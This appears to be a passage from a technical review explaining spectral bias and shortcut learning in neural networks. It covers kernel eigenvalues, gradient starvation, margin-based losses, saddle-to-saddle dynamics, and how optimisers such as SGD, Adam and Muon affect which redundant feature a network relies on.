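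One version of this experiment kept the wave's function frequency fixed and varied its image frequency by running the wave along different directions in the space of images, each a striped pattern of a particular fineness. The network learned the wave more easily along coarse stripes than along fine ones, so function frequency alone does not determine how easily a wave is learned. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that this may be because coarse patterns are more common in natural photographs, or because convolutional networks are biased towards them whatever the data, but they leave the cause open.

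Their other method doesn't change the labels. They gradually blended one test image into another, recorded the network's output along the way, and measured how much of its variation was high-frequency. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency share rose during training between images of different classes, as spectral bias would suggest, but fell between images of the same class. The gap between the two shares was larger in more accurate networks.

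On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the function also came to vary faster between classes during training. Within classes, its frequency sometimes fell, as in residual networks, and sometimes rose, though more slowly than between classes. The frequency within a class was higher when the images were more varied. Training therefore does not steadily raise the frequency within classes, at least on these paths. The paths are an imperfect sample of the function because they pass through blends of two photographs, which resemble no natural image.

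### What the order depends on

The bias toward low frequencies depends partly on the activation function. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, studied a simplified network with $n$ units in which only the output weights change. With ReLU units, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as $n^4$, reaching the order of a hundred million for 100 units. With "Hat" units, which rise to a peak and fall back to zero, the ratio stays bounded as $n$ grows.

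Hong and colleagues then trained full networks on $\sin x + \sin 3x + \sin 5x$. The tanh and ReLU networks learned the three waves in order, lowest frequency first, but the Hat network showed no clear order. The activation function may not explain the whole difference, because the Hat network's random starting weights were eight times as spread out as the others', and the Fourier argument implies that larger weights also weaken the order. They also cite evidence that Hat units improve accuracy on image classification. If removing the order doesn't harm accuracy, the order is unlikely to be the main reason networks generalise.

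The loss also affects how quickly a network learns each frequency. Xu, Zhang and Cai note that adding the output's slope to the loss multiplies the influence of frequency $k$ on training by $k$, so the network learns high frequencies faster.

The distribution of the data changes the patterns and their eigenvalues. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues summarise a later result from Basri's group, which found that networks learn faster where training inputs are dense, and that partway through training the learned function contains higher frequencies there. Rahaman and colleagues add that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on an intricately curved surface in the input space. A function can change often along such a surface while varying slowly in the space around it.

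A network's initial function can reverse the observed order in which low- and high-frequency errors fall. Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, trained small ReLU networks on the surface of a sphere. In one case, the target was zero everywhere and the network started from a rapidly varying function, and the high-frequency errors fell before the low-frequency ones. Zhai concludes that the frequency principle is a tendency rather than a rule.

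Zhai's example weakens the kernel argument less than it seems to, because Zhai compares how much each error falls, while the eigenvalues determine what fraction of it disappears. Suppose the low-frequency error starts at 0.001 with eigenvalue 1, and the high-frequency error starts at 1 with eigenvalue 0.01. The high-frequency error initially falls ten times as fast in absolute terms, but the low-frequency error falls a hundred times as fast relative to its size. The example is also flawed because the network, as Zhai writes it, has no bias terms, and the starting function consists only of odd frequencies above 3. By Basri and colleagues' theorem, such a network could match that function only at the 100 sampled points.

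Wang and Gu isolate the effect of gradient descent by studying models that add up fixed functions and train only their multipliers, so the training dynamics can be solved exactly. When the fixed functions were sine and cosine waves of equal size, the error at every frequency shrank by 1% per step, and after 500 steps the model had learned 99.3% of every wave in the target. Making the waves smaller as their frequency rises causes the model to learn low frequencies first again. Gradient descent therefore learns fastest along directions with large eigenvalues, and the model's design determines the order in which it learns frequencies.

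They also distinguish between two reasons a model may contain little of a high frequency, which are that it learns the frequency slowly or that it cannot fully represent it. If a model can represent only 10% of a wave, the wave's amplitude in the model will always be small, even if the model learns that 10% immediately. When a target contains two frequencies, learning one can also disturb the other, and a large difference in their amplitudes can change which one the model learns first. The tenfold range of amplitudes in Rahaman and colleagues' experiment was not large enough to change the order.

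### Why an order of learning is not a final choice

If training continues and every eigenvalue is positive, all the errors on the training inputs eventually go to zero, including the high-frequency ones. Rahaman and colleagues illustrated this by adding a wave to the labels of two classes of MNIST digits. When the wave had a high frequency, the network learned the digits first, and its error on the clean labels reached a minimum early in training. The error rose again as the network learned the wave too. Stopping early would have kept only the low-frequency part.

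A network needs both the slow wave and the fast wave to fit a target made of the two, but when colour and shape each predict the labels perfectly, it can fit them using either one. If the classes are coded as +1 and −1, the colour rule and the shape rule have the same value on every training image. Splitting the training errors into eigenvectors therefore gives the same result for both rules, so one cannot tell from the eigenvalues of the training set alone which rule the network is learning. The rules differ only on conflict inputs, where colour and shape predict different classes, and these have no labels and so no errors to correct.

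The usual argument for bridging this gap is that learning the low-frequency rule first removes the error, leaving nothing to drive further learning. That would explain why the networks Shah and colleagues studied relied entirely on the linear feature. It fits less well with their noisy version, where the linear feature left some errors but the networks still did not rely on the slabs.

Some evidence concerns the function a network has learned by the end of training. Basri and colleagues left a gap in the training data for a deep network, and the network filled it with a slowly varying curve instead of a more direct one that would have needed some higher frequencies. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs to a 10-bit parity rule. Parity is a high-frequency function, but a small sample of it can appear to contain low frequencies. The network learned these spurious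 low frequencies and generalised badly, although the parity rule would have fitted the same sample perfectly. They conclude that, among the functions that fit the data, training favours one with more of its amplitude at low frequencies.

Neither experiment tests which of two competing image features a network uses. In a wide network with a fixed kernel $K$, the output for an image of a blue circle also depends on the values of $K$ between that image and each training image.

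## How kernel eigenvalues determine reliance on a feature

When colour and shape each predict every label, a network can continue to rely more on whichever it learns faster, because learning that feature leaves little error to drive learning of the other. A linear model with two inputs illustrates this.

The colour input is 3 for red and −3 for blue. The shape input is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The training images are red circles with label 1 and blue squares with label −1. The model gives each input a weight and adds the results:

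$$f = w_{\text{colour}}\,x_{\text{colour}} + w_{\text{shape}}\,x_{\text{shape}}.$$

Both weights start at zero. For each example, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input that weight multiplies, so the colour weight grows three times as fast as the shape weight. The colour input is also three times as large, so colour always contributes nine times as much to the output as shape does. When the weights reach 0.3 and 0.1, the output for a red circle is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The error is now zero, and both weights stop changing.

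For a blue circle, the output is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the model classifies it with the blue squares. Colour determines every answer, although it contributes only 90% of the output. It also determines the answer when the two inputs are equally large. For example, −1 for colour and 1 for shape gives −0.2.

Other weights would fit the labels equally well, such as 0 and 1, which would make the model use only shape. Gradient descent from zero never reaches them, because every step changes the weights in the same three-to-one ratio. It ends at the fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares. The result also depends on the starting weights. If they are −0.2 and 0.6, the model's initial output on both training images is again zero, but the weights end at 0.1 and 0.7 and the model relies more on shape.

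A very wide network behaves similarly if its neural tangent kernel stays fixed. Suppose the kernel value of two images depends only on whether they share a colour and whether they share a shape. On the four combinations of colour and shape, the colour rule and the shape rule are then eigenvectors of the kernel, with eigenvalues $\lambda_{\text{colour}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{shape}}$. Let $c$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let $s$ be 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. A network that starts with zero output and fits the red circles and blue squares exactly ends up computing

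$$f = \frac{\lambda_{\text{colour}}\,c + \lambda_{\text{shape}}\,s}{\lambda_{\text{colour}} + \lambda_{\text{shape}}}.$$

In the linear model, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, computed over all four combinations because the training images alone cannot distinguish the two rules. The feature with the larger eigenvalue determines the predicted label on both conflict inputs. Equivalently, the network gives a blue circle the label of the training image that has the larger kernel value with it.

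### Varying predictivity and availability separately

In this example, both features are equally predictive, but colour is more available because its scale is larger. Hermann and colleagues varied availability and predictivity independently. Each of their synthetic examples has a label of 1 or −1 and two hidden values, one for a "shortcut" feature and one for a "core" feature. Each value is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at $\mu$ for label 1 and $-\mu$ for label −1. The value of $\mu$ determines how predictive the feature is. With $\mu = 1.28$, the sign of the hidden value matches the label 90% of the time.

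They set availability by multiplying each hidden value by a scale and a random direction in a 100-dimensional input space, then adding the two results. Even an ideal classifier may rely more on one feature than the other, so they define *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance score minus the ideal classifier's.

Eight-layer ReLU networks favoured the larger-scale feature when both features were 90% predictive. When the difference in scale was large enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased when the shortcut was 85% predictive and had 64 times the scale of the core feature. When the features were equally predictive, ReLU and tanh networks were more biased than linear networks. The trained networks also preferred the shortcut when both features had the same scale but the core feature had first passed through more layers of a random network.

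Hermann and colleagues also used the hidden values to generate images of a circle and a square at random positions, with each value setting the colour of one shape. When the two shapes were equally predictive, a ResNet-18's bias towards the circle grew as the circle's area increased to five times the original. At four times the original area, the bias persisted even when the circle was less predictive than the square. A larger object's colour affects more pixels, so enlarging an object probably affects the kernel in much the same way as increasing a feature's scale.

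Kernel eigenvalues may help explain why classifiers often rely on the background of a photograph. The Waterbirds dataset pastes pictures of waterbirds and landbirds onto scenes of water or land. ResNet-18 networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. They relied on it less when researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

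### Why a linear network can look unbiased

The linear networks in these experiments showed little bias, and Hermann and colleagues prove that such networks have none. This seems to contradict the 90/10 example, which is a linear model.

The theorem concerns very wide networks with one hidden layer, in the limit where the spread within each class shrinks to zero. Each class is then a single point, so the features are perfectly redundant, as in the example. The linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue. For equally predictive features with scales of 3 and 1, this eigenfunction is the 90/10 rule.

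Bias is measured by how far the learned function changes direction, ignoring its overall size, when each feature is rescaled slightly. The linear case has only one eigenfunction, so rescaling can change only the function's size. The measure is therefore zero for every linear network, however unequally the two features contribute.

For ReLU networks, approximating the kernel with a quadratic function gives two eigenfunctions with equal eigenvalues. The measure now shows a bias towards the feature with the larger product of scale and $\mu$. This bias favors a feature that is 85% predictive over one that is 90% predictive once the less predictive feature's scale is 1.24 times as large. A simulation with the exact ReLU kernel and 50 training examples showed the same pattern.

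The ReLU theorem also depends on coding the classes as 0 and 1. With −1 and 1 in the same formulas, one of the eigenfunctions drops out, and the ReLU network learns the same 90/10 function as the linear network. The experiments therefore give better evidence than the theorems do that nonlinear networks are more biased.

The linear networks in the experiments were nearly unbiased because the features were noisy. Each feature was sometimes wrong when the other was right, so the two were not redundant. Such data have a single best linear function, and rescaling a feature does not change its predictions, because if the feature is three times as large, a weight one third as large gives the same output.

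A small amount of noise can change the solution that training converges to, but training may take a long time to reach it. Suppose colour and shape each carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before the model receives them at scales of 3 and 1. Each feature alone still predicts virtually every label. The best linear fit under squared error now averages the two features, which reduces the noise, so each contributes half of the output. Gradient descent first reaches a split of about 90/10 between colour and shape, then moves towards 50/50 about 560 times more slowly.

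The result also depends on where the noise enters. If the two inputs carry equal noise *after* scaling, colour is more reliable, and the best fit stays at 90/10. A nonlinear network can represent many more functions than a linear one, so with the same number of noisy examples, training has more influence on which function it learns. This is probably why the nonlinear networks were more biased.

### When most examples favour the shortcut

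A feature can also gain an advantage because it predicts the label for most training examples. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) study clustered data in which the shortcut agrees with the label except in a few small clusters.

Let cluster $k$ contain a share $\pi_k$ of the data, let $m_k$ be the distance of its centre from zero, and let $v$ be the average variance within clusters. If the centres lie in perpendicular directions, the linear kernel's eigenvalue for cluster $k$ is

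$$\lambda_k = v + \pi_k m_k^2.$$

The network therefore learns the directions of large clusters faster. After training on the squared error, the size of its weight in direction $k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{v + \pi_k m_k^2}.$$

Suppose two centres are at distance 1, and their clusters hold 90% and 10% of the data. With a variance of 0.001, the final weights are 0.999 and 0.990, so the difference in speed barely affects them. With a variance of 0.1, they are 0.90 and 0.50. Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern in a two-layer ReLU network trained on four clusters. Changing the cluster shares moved the decision boundary only when the variance was large.

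A large cluster share causes both the fast learning and the lasting influence here. The fast learning does not cause the lasting influence, because the formula for $w_k$ describes the best linear fit to the data, which any method that minimises the squared error would find.

Lim and colleagues note that moving a centre further from zero raises the eigenvalue but can lower the weight, because a larger input needs a smaller weight. The contribution to the output at the cluster's own centre, $w_k m_k$, still rises with distance. Whether the network follows the feature with the larger eigenvalue therefore depends on how large each feature is in the conflict input.

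### Gradient starvation and the margin

Most classifiers train on the *cross-entropy* loss instead of the squared error. Its gradient on an example shrinks as the network assigns more probability to the correct class, but never reaches zero. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

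In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to features of different strength. Once a network classifies an example confidently using one feature, that example provides little gradient for learning other features. With two classes, a score of 5 in favour of the correct class reduces the gradient to less than 1% of its maximum.

They illustrate this with a ReLU network trained on two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line separated the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Weight decay, dropout and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

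Their theorem shows that, in a network with a fixed kernel and two weakly coupled directions, strengthening the stronger direction reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. These directions come from the kernel and need not correspond to features such as colour or shape. Hermann and colleagues note that this "strength" mixes predictivity with availability.

The linear example shows a similar effect without cross-entropy. Raising colour's scale from 3 to 10 lowers shape's share of the output from 10% to 1%. Under either loss, two redundant features reduce the same error, so the more one feature reduces it, the less remains for the other to reduce.

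Pezeshki and colleagues propose *spectral decoupling*, a penalty on large outputs. They tested it on digits whose colour matched the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. The penalised network still learned colour, since it had the same 9.4% accuracy as the ordinary network on coloured images with the digits removed. But it was less confident on these images, so shape could outweigh colour when a digit was present.

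*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation based on the *margin*, which is how far an example's score lies on the correct side of zero. If a linear rule can fit every label, gradient descent on cross-entropy turns the weights towards the *maximum-margin* solution, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

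In their experiment, one feature matches every label and has a scale of 1, a shortcut matches 90% of the labels and has a scale of 10, and the other 298 inputs are pure noise. A linear model fitted all 1,000 training examples, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched only 10% of the labels. The model had relied on the shortcut for most of the training examples and used the noise inputs to memorise the exceptions.

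This strategy can need much smaller weights than the correct rule. By a rough calculation with ten exceptions and 1,000 noise inputs, its squared weights add up to about 0.1, compared with 1 for using the perfect feature alone. Shah and colleagues' networks may have done something similar when the linear feature was unreliable, since they too fitted most of the exceptions without generalising to new ones. Counting linear pieces could not have predicted which feature the network relied on in Puli and colleagues' experiment, because both features are linear.

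They propose losses that penalise margins above a threshold, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. In their linear data, which has fewer input dimensions than examples, only the perfect feature can give every example the same margin. On Waterbirds, these losses raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. Spectral decoupling, one of these losses, did best. It also works on their linear data, where an assumption behind the gradient-starvation analysis fails, so equal margins explain its success there better than gradient starvation does.

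Lim and colleagues prove that controlling the margin does not always remove the shortcut's influence. As the penalty on outputs grows, the outputs shrink towards zero and every example affects the weights nearly equally. The ratios between the weights then approach those of the squared-error fit, which still favours the larger clusters. This is compatible with the result of Puli and colleagues because their perfect feature contains no noise, whereas variance within clusters prevents a linear rule from giving every example the same margin.

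When both features predict the label perfectly, as in the 3-to-1 example, controlling the margin does not change how much the model relies on each one. Any weights that fit the two training images give them equal margins. Penalties on the output also change the two weights in a 3-to-1 ratio, and the maximum-margin solution is again 0.3 and 0.1. The theories differ on why an imperfect shortcut survives, but they all give the 90/10 split in this simplest case.

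### What can be calculated before training

If the kernel stays fixed, researchers can predict reliance without training the network. They calculate the untrained network's kernel values among the training images and between those images and a set of conflict inputs, then solve a set of linear equations to get the trained network's output on each conflict input.

The slab data would be a demanding test of the kernel explanation. In a linear model, the contributions of redundant features add up, so nine shape inputs with a scale of 1 would balance one colour input with a scale of 3. Yet Shah and colleagues' networks relied on one simple, linear feature and not on the 249 complex ones. A fixed kernel can explain this only if the complex features' combined contribution is much smaller than that of the linear feature.

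For real images, Lim and colleagues measure how closely a set of labels aligns with the kernel eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues, which they also call availability. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, labels based partly on the shortcut scored higher than the true labels. This is weak evidence that availability predicts reliance on the shortcut, because they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's answers. The network also matched the shortcut labels only slightly better than the true ones, at about 83% against 82% on Waterbirds and 95.3% against 95.1% on CelebA.

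In their more informative experiment, 95% of the cats in the training images were dark, but only 5% of the dogs were. Under the shortcut labels, dark cats were labeled as cats and every other animal as a dog. For a ResNet-18 with random starting weights, these labels had higher availability than the true ones, and the network's answers followed them. For a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, the true labels had higher availability, and its answers depended more on them. A useful prediction therefore has to use the network's actual initial weights.

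The availability measure failed on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds. Background had lower availability than the true labels throughout training, but the network's predictions matched the background more closely. The network had first learned to classify every bird as a landbird, which was correct for most of the training images. The true labels matched this early rule more closely than the background labels did, which raised their availability relative to the background's.

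Training also changes the kernel in networks of ordinary width. Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, prove that wide linear networks of any depth learn fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, whatever the labels are. In nonlinear image classifiers, they find this effect mainly early in training and suggest that other factors gradually become more important. A kernel calculated before training is therefore most useful for predicting which feature a network learns first. It also predicts which features the trained network relies on if the network fits the labels before the kernel has changed much.

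## Networks that learn their own features, and the effect of the optimiser

With a fixed kernel, training changes how much each feature contributes to the output but not how easily the network can extract it. Networks of ordinary width also change their internal features as they train, and this can turn a moderate preference for one feature into nearly total reliance on it. How much the internal features change depends largely on the size of the initial weights.

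### Why small starting weights matter

Take the colour input with a scale of 3 and the shape input with a scale of 1, but multiply each input by two weights in a row instead of one:

$$f = a_{\text{colour}}\,b_{\text{colour}}\,x_{\text{colour}} + a_{\text{shape}}\,b_{\text{shape}}\,x_{\text{shape}}.$$

This *diagonal linear network* can compute the same functions as the earlier model, but it trains differently. The gradient for each $a$ is proportional to its partner $b$, and vice versa, so larger pairs of weights grow faster.

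Suppose all four weights start at 0.01. By the time the network fits the labels, shape's product $ab$ has grown about 15-fold, and colour's product has grown by the cube of that factor, or more than 3,000-fold. Colour then supplies 99.85% of the output for a red circle, compared with 90% in the earlier model. Nine shape inputs would balance one colour input with a fixed kernel, but here they supply only 1.3% of the output.

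The kernel of this network multiplies each feature by $a^2 + b^2$. This multiplier is the same for colour and shape at the start of training, but by the end it is more than 200 times as large for colour as for shape. A kernel calculated before training would not reflect this difference.

If the weights start at 10 instead, and we subtract the network's initial output so that it still starts at zero, changing each weight by less than 0.2% is enough to fit the labels. The kernel hardly changes, and the split returns to about 90/10.

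Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, distinguish a *kernel* or *lazy* regime, in which the kernel stays nearly fixed, from an *active* or *rich* regime, in which the network learns features. Small starting weights can lead to the active regime, as can large learning rates, noisy training and weight decay.

### How a two-layer linear network learns

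In an ordinary two-layer linear network, every hidden unit receives every input. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues analysed how such networks learn. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a version of their argument.

A matrix can record how strongly each input varies with each output label. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into *modes*. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value $s$ measures how strongly the two are related.

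1. When the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero, so the error is almost the whole target. Each layer then grows in proportion to the other layer's weights.

2. Along a mode of strength $s$, the weights in both layers grow as $e^{st}$. The strongest mode outgrows the rest, and all the hidden units come to point in nearly the same direction. If the starting weights have size $\varepsilon$, the weights along the second mode have only reached about $\varepsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$ when those along the first reach ordinary size.

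3. Growth stops when the network has learned the mode. Let $a$ be the product of the two layers' weights along one mode. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the layers are balanced and aligned with the modes, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a).$$

The factor $a$ makes learning slow at first, and the factor $s-a$ brings learning to a stop as $a$ approaches $s$. The table shows the solution for modes of strength 3 and 1, with $a$ starting at 0.0001.

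| Time | Strong mode learned | Weak mode learned | Either mode, single-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 4% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 23% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 69% | 99% |
| 6 | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The single-layer network learns both modes at the same relative speed, because its speed depends only on the inputs, which have equal variance. In the two-layer network, speed also depends on how strongly a mode predicts the labels, so this strength affects the order of learning as well as the final fit.

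This order doesn't determine whether the network relies more on colour or shape if it has only one output score, because there is then only one mode. The mode's input pattern contains colour and shape in the ratio 3 to 1. Every hidden unit grows in that direction, and the trained network has the 90/10 split again. The diagonal network produced a different split because each feature had its own pair of weights. Learning features therefore makes reliance more extreme only if the architecture allows the features to grow separately.

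### From one saddle point to the next

The loss of the two-layer linear network falls in steps, with long plateaus between them. On each plateau the weights are near a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. Zhang, Saxe and Latham argue that networks of many architectures learn by moving from one saddle point to the next, using more *effective units* after each move. A unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in the input).

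The best fit of a narrow network can become a saddle point in a wider one. Suppose we widen the network by adding a unit with zero weights, or by copying a unit and dividing its outgoing weight between the two copies. The wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero, although other weights could now fit the data better.

A wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one during training. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. ReLU units can act as one even if their weights are only proportional. In a linear network, any unit whose weights are a linear combination of the others' is redundant.

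The remaining part explains why training stays near these narrow solutions. In linear networks, the strongest mode outgrows the others, as in the table. In simplified attention, one *unit* outgrows the others, because each unit's growth rate rises with the square of its size. Under the equation $dv/dt = v^2$, a unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99, while a unit that starts at 0.008 has only reached about 0.04 by then.

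These two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding hidden units hardly changed the learning curve of a linear network, but adding heads shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because the largest starting values were closer together with more heads. Making all the modes equally strong removed the later plateaus in the linear network but not in linear attention.

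A function is simple here if a network needs few effective units to represent it. For a ReLU network, this means the function has few kinks. A linear rule needs fewer kinks than a slab rule, which helps explain why Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the slabs. Once a network with few effective units fits every label, no error remains to drive it to the next stage. But the number of units can't rank two features by simplicity when both need the same number, as with two linear features of different scale.

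The results about saddle points and identical units apply to deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between them has narrower assumptions:

- The steps are infinitely small, and the loss is the squared error.
- The network has two layers, and each unit's response is a linear or quadratic function of its incoming weights. For other networks, including ReLU networks, Zhang, Saxe and Latham rely on simulations and conjecture.
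- The weights start near a solution with fewer effective units than the task needs. Small random weights satisfy this, but large ones generally don't.

There are exceptions. Tanh networks with small starting weights align their units early in training, but this alignment may not last, so these networks probably don't move between saddle points in general. A linear network with one output needs only one effective unit, so it has no later stages.

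Bantzis and colleagues prove a related result for deep ReLU networks. Along the fastest route away from the first saddle point, where all the weights are zero, a single direction dominates the weight matrices of the deeper layers. Its singular value in layer $\ell$ exceeds the others by a factor of order $\ell^{1/4}$. Early layers can be more complex, and in one example the first layer needs two directions. The behaviour at later saddle points is still a conjecture.

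A rule that a network can represent with few units may still be hard to learn. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, consider the parity of $k$ bits out of $D$. A network that knows which bits matter needs only about $k$ units. In their model of learning from noisy gradients, if the network has to discover the bits, the variety of units it needs grows roughly as $D^{k-1}$ at a fixed noise level.

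### A theorem for one linear feature and one slab

Shah and colleagues prove that a ReLU network comes to rely on a linear feature rather than a slab, even though either one alone predicts every label. Each input has $d$ coordinates. The first is the linear feature, which equals the label, 1 or −1. The second is a 3-slab, which is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other. The rest are random noise.

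The network has one layer of $k$ hidden units. Training changes only their incoming weights, which start small, and the output weights stay at $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$. The loss is the *hinge loss*, which is zero for an example once its score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. The theorem assumes that there are at least on the order of $d^2$ training examples and that each batch contains a fixed fraction of them.

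After a constant number of steps, with high probability, the weights of every hidden unit satisfy

$$|w_{\text{linear}}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{\text{slab}}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right).$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the linear weight is $\sqrt{d}$ times the slab weight, or about 100 times for 10,000 coordinates. The slab weight stays close to its random starting value. Shah and colleagues add that the result holds even when the linear coordinate separates the classes by a much smaller margin than the slab coordinate.

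The network may learn the linear coordinate first because that coordinate averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, so most examples push its weight the same way. If the slab's outer values are equally common, the slab averages zero in both classes, and the examples' effects on its weight nearly cancel. The slab becomes usable once the network's units respond differently to its two outer values, but by then the linear weights have removed most of the loss. When $|w_{\text{linear}}| = 2/\sqrt{k}$, the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of about 1, where the hinge loss reaches zero.

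The theorem covers a few steps of training with one slab and fixed output weights. But unlike the general spectral-bias results, it describes the final classifier in a case where both features predict every label.

In this example, the linear feature affects the class averages, but the slab affects only the spread around them. A separate line of work studies how networks learn simple statistics of the data before more complex ones. Vasudeva and colleagues trace an early form of this idea to Kalimeris and colleagues, who found in 2019 that networks trained with SGD first predict much like the best linear classifier and later use more complex features. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt studied the idea in terms of the data distribution in 2023. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) continued this work, and *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of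 transformers* (2024) extended it to transformers.

### Adam takes larger steps along weak gradients

All the derivations so far assume gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Without its running averages of past gradients, Adam becomes *sign descent*, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction.

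The choice of optimiser can change which feature a model relies on, even in a model with one weight per input. Suppose there is one colour input with a scale of 3 and four identical shape inputs with a scale of 1. Gradient descent makes the colour weight three times as large as each shape weight, so the total contributions of colour and shape are in the ratio 9 to 4 and the model relies more on colour. Sign descent makes all five weights equal, which changes the ratio to 3 to 4, so the model relies more on shape.

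Vasudeva and colleagues prove that sign descent produces the same kind of bent boundary that Adam learned on their Gaussian clusters, assuming unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss. Under sign descent, the hidden units with positive output weights generally split between two diagonal directions, whereas gradient descent turns every unit towards the first feature.

They also tested images in which the digit and the colour of a patch each predicted the label perfectly. Images of the digit 0 had a small red patch in one corner, and images of 1 and 2 had a green one. They trained a two-layer network to the same loss with SGD and with Adam, then swapped the patch colours in the test images. Accuracy on the digits was then 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. The SGD network's predictions matched a linear model's on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network. Both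 networks used the digits to some extent, but the Adam network relied less on the patch.

The benefit nearly disappeared on MNIST-CIFAR as the digit, which is the easy feature, came close to predicting the label perfectly. Vasudeva and colleagues varied how often the digit matched the label, while the photograph always matched it. The figures below are for a ResNet-18 on its worst-performing group of images. "Decoded" accuracy is measured after retraining only the last layer on balanced data.

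| Digit matches the label | SGD | Adam | SGD, decoded | Adam, decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.8% | 14.2% | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| 99% of the time | 0.0% | 0.2% | 60.4% | 71.4% |

At 99%, the Adam network still represented the photographs better, but its answers hardly used them.

On natural photographs the difference was small. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.4% on Waterbirds and from 67.6% to 68.2% on CelebA, within the reported error. The gains were larger on two text datasets, where it rose from 54.4% to 67.2% and from 43.7% to 69.6%. These four experiments started from pretrained networks.

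In another experiment, the inputs were yes/no values, with an easy feature that agreed with the label about 90% of the time and a hard one that always matched it. The network learned the easy feature equally early under SGD and Adam. It then kept that feature under SGD while slowly learning part of the hard one, whereas under Adam it largely lost the easy feature as it learned the hard one. Test accuracy was 89.5% with SGD and 99.2% with Adam, so knowing which feature the network learned first would not have been enough to predict the outcome.

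### Muon learns strong and weak modes together

Muon instead treats each layer's update as a matrix and makes all its nonzero singular values approximately equal, so the weights move about as far in weak directions as in strong ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) notes that developers have already used it to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4.

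For theory, they use a simplified version with exact equalisation and no momentum. In the two-layer linear network, the learned strength of each mode is then

$$a(t) = \min(t^2, s).$$

All the modes grow together, and the weakest finishes first. The mode of strength 1 finishes at time 1 and the mode of strength 3 at time 1.7, the reverse of the order under gradient descent. The network never passes through the saddle points where it would use only the strong mode. Under similar assumptions, simplified Muon also trains all the heads of a linear attention model at once, whereas gradient descent trains them one by one.

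They then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position identified the class. On conflict inputs, where each digit had the pixel of a different class, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, while the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. They used the same architecture and training images for both networks and tuned the learning rate for each optimiser, but they report weight decay only for Muon, so the form of the updates may not explain the whole difference.

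Muon doesn't always favour the shortcut. Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD reached the higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel when training used a faint pixel, but Muon did when the pixel was bright. This matches the linear theory, in which SGD concentrates on the stronger feature while Muon learns both, if the digit is a stronger feature than the faint pixel but a weaker one than the bright pixel.

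Muon's more even learning can also cause a network to fail to learn a rule that several tasks share. In one experiment, a linear network had to learn a single mapping between seven input sources and seven output destinations from only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted these 14 perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right outputs for the other 35, using a hidden layer with about four significant directions, the number the mapping needs. The network trained with simplified Muon used many more directions and generalised poorly.

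Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a two-layer transformer trained to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with SGD, it handled the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the familiar step of 2, but when trained with Muon, it did badly on −2. These tasks are small and artificial, and the researchers leave open what happens at larger scale.

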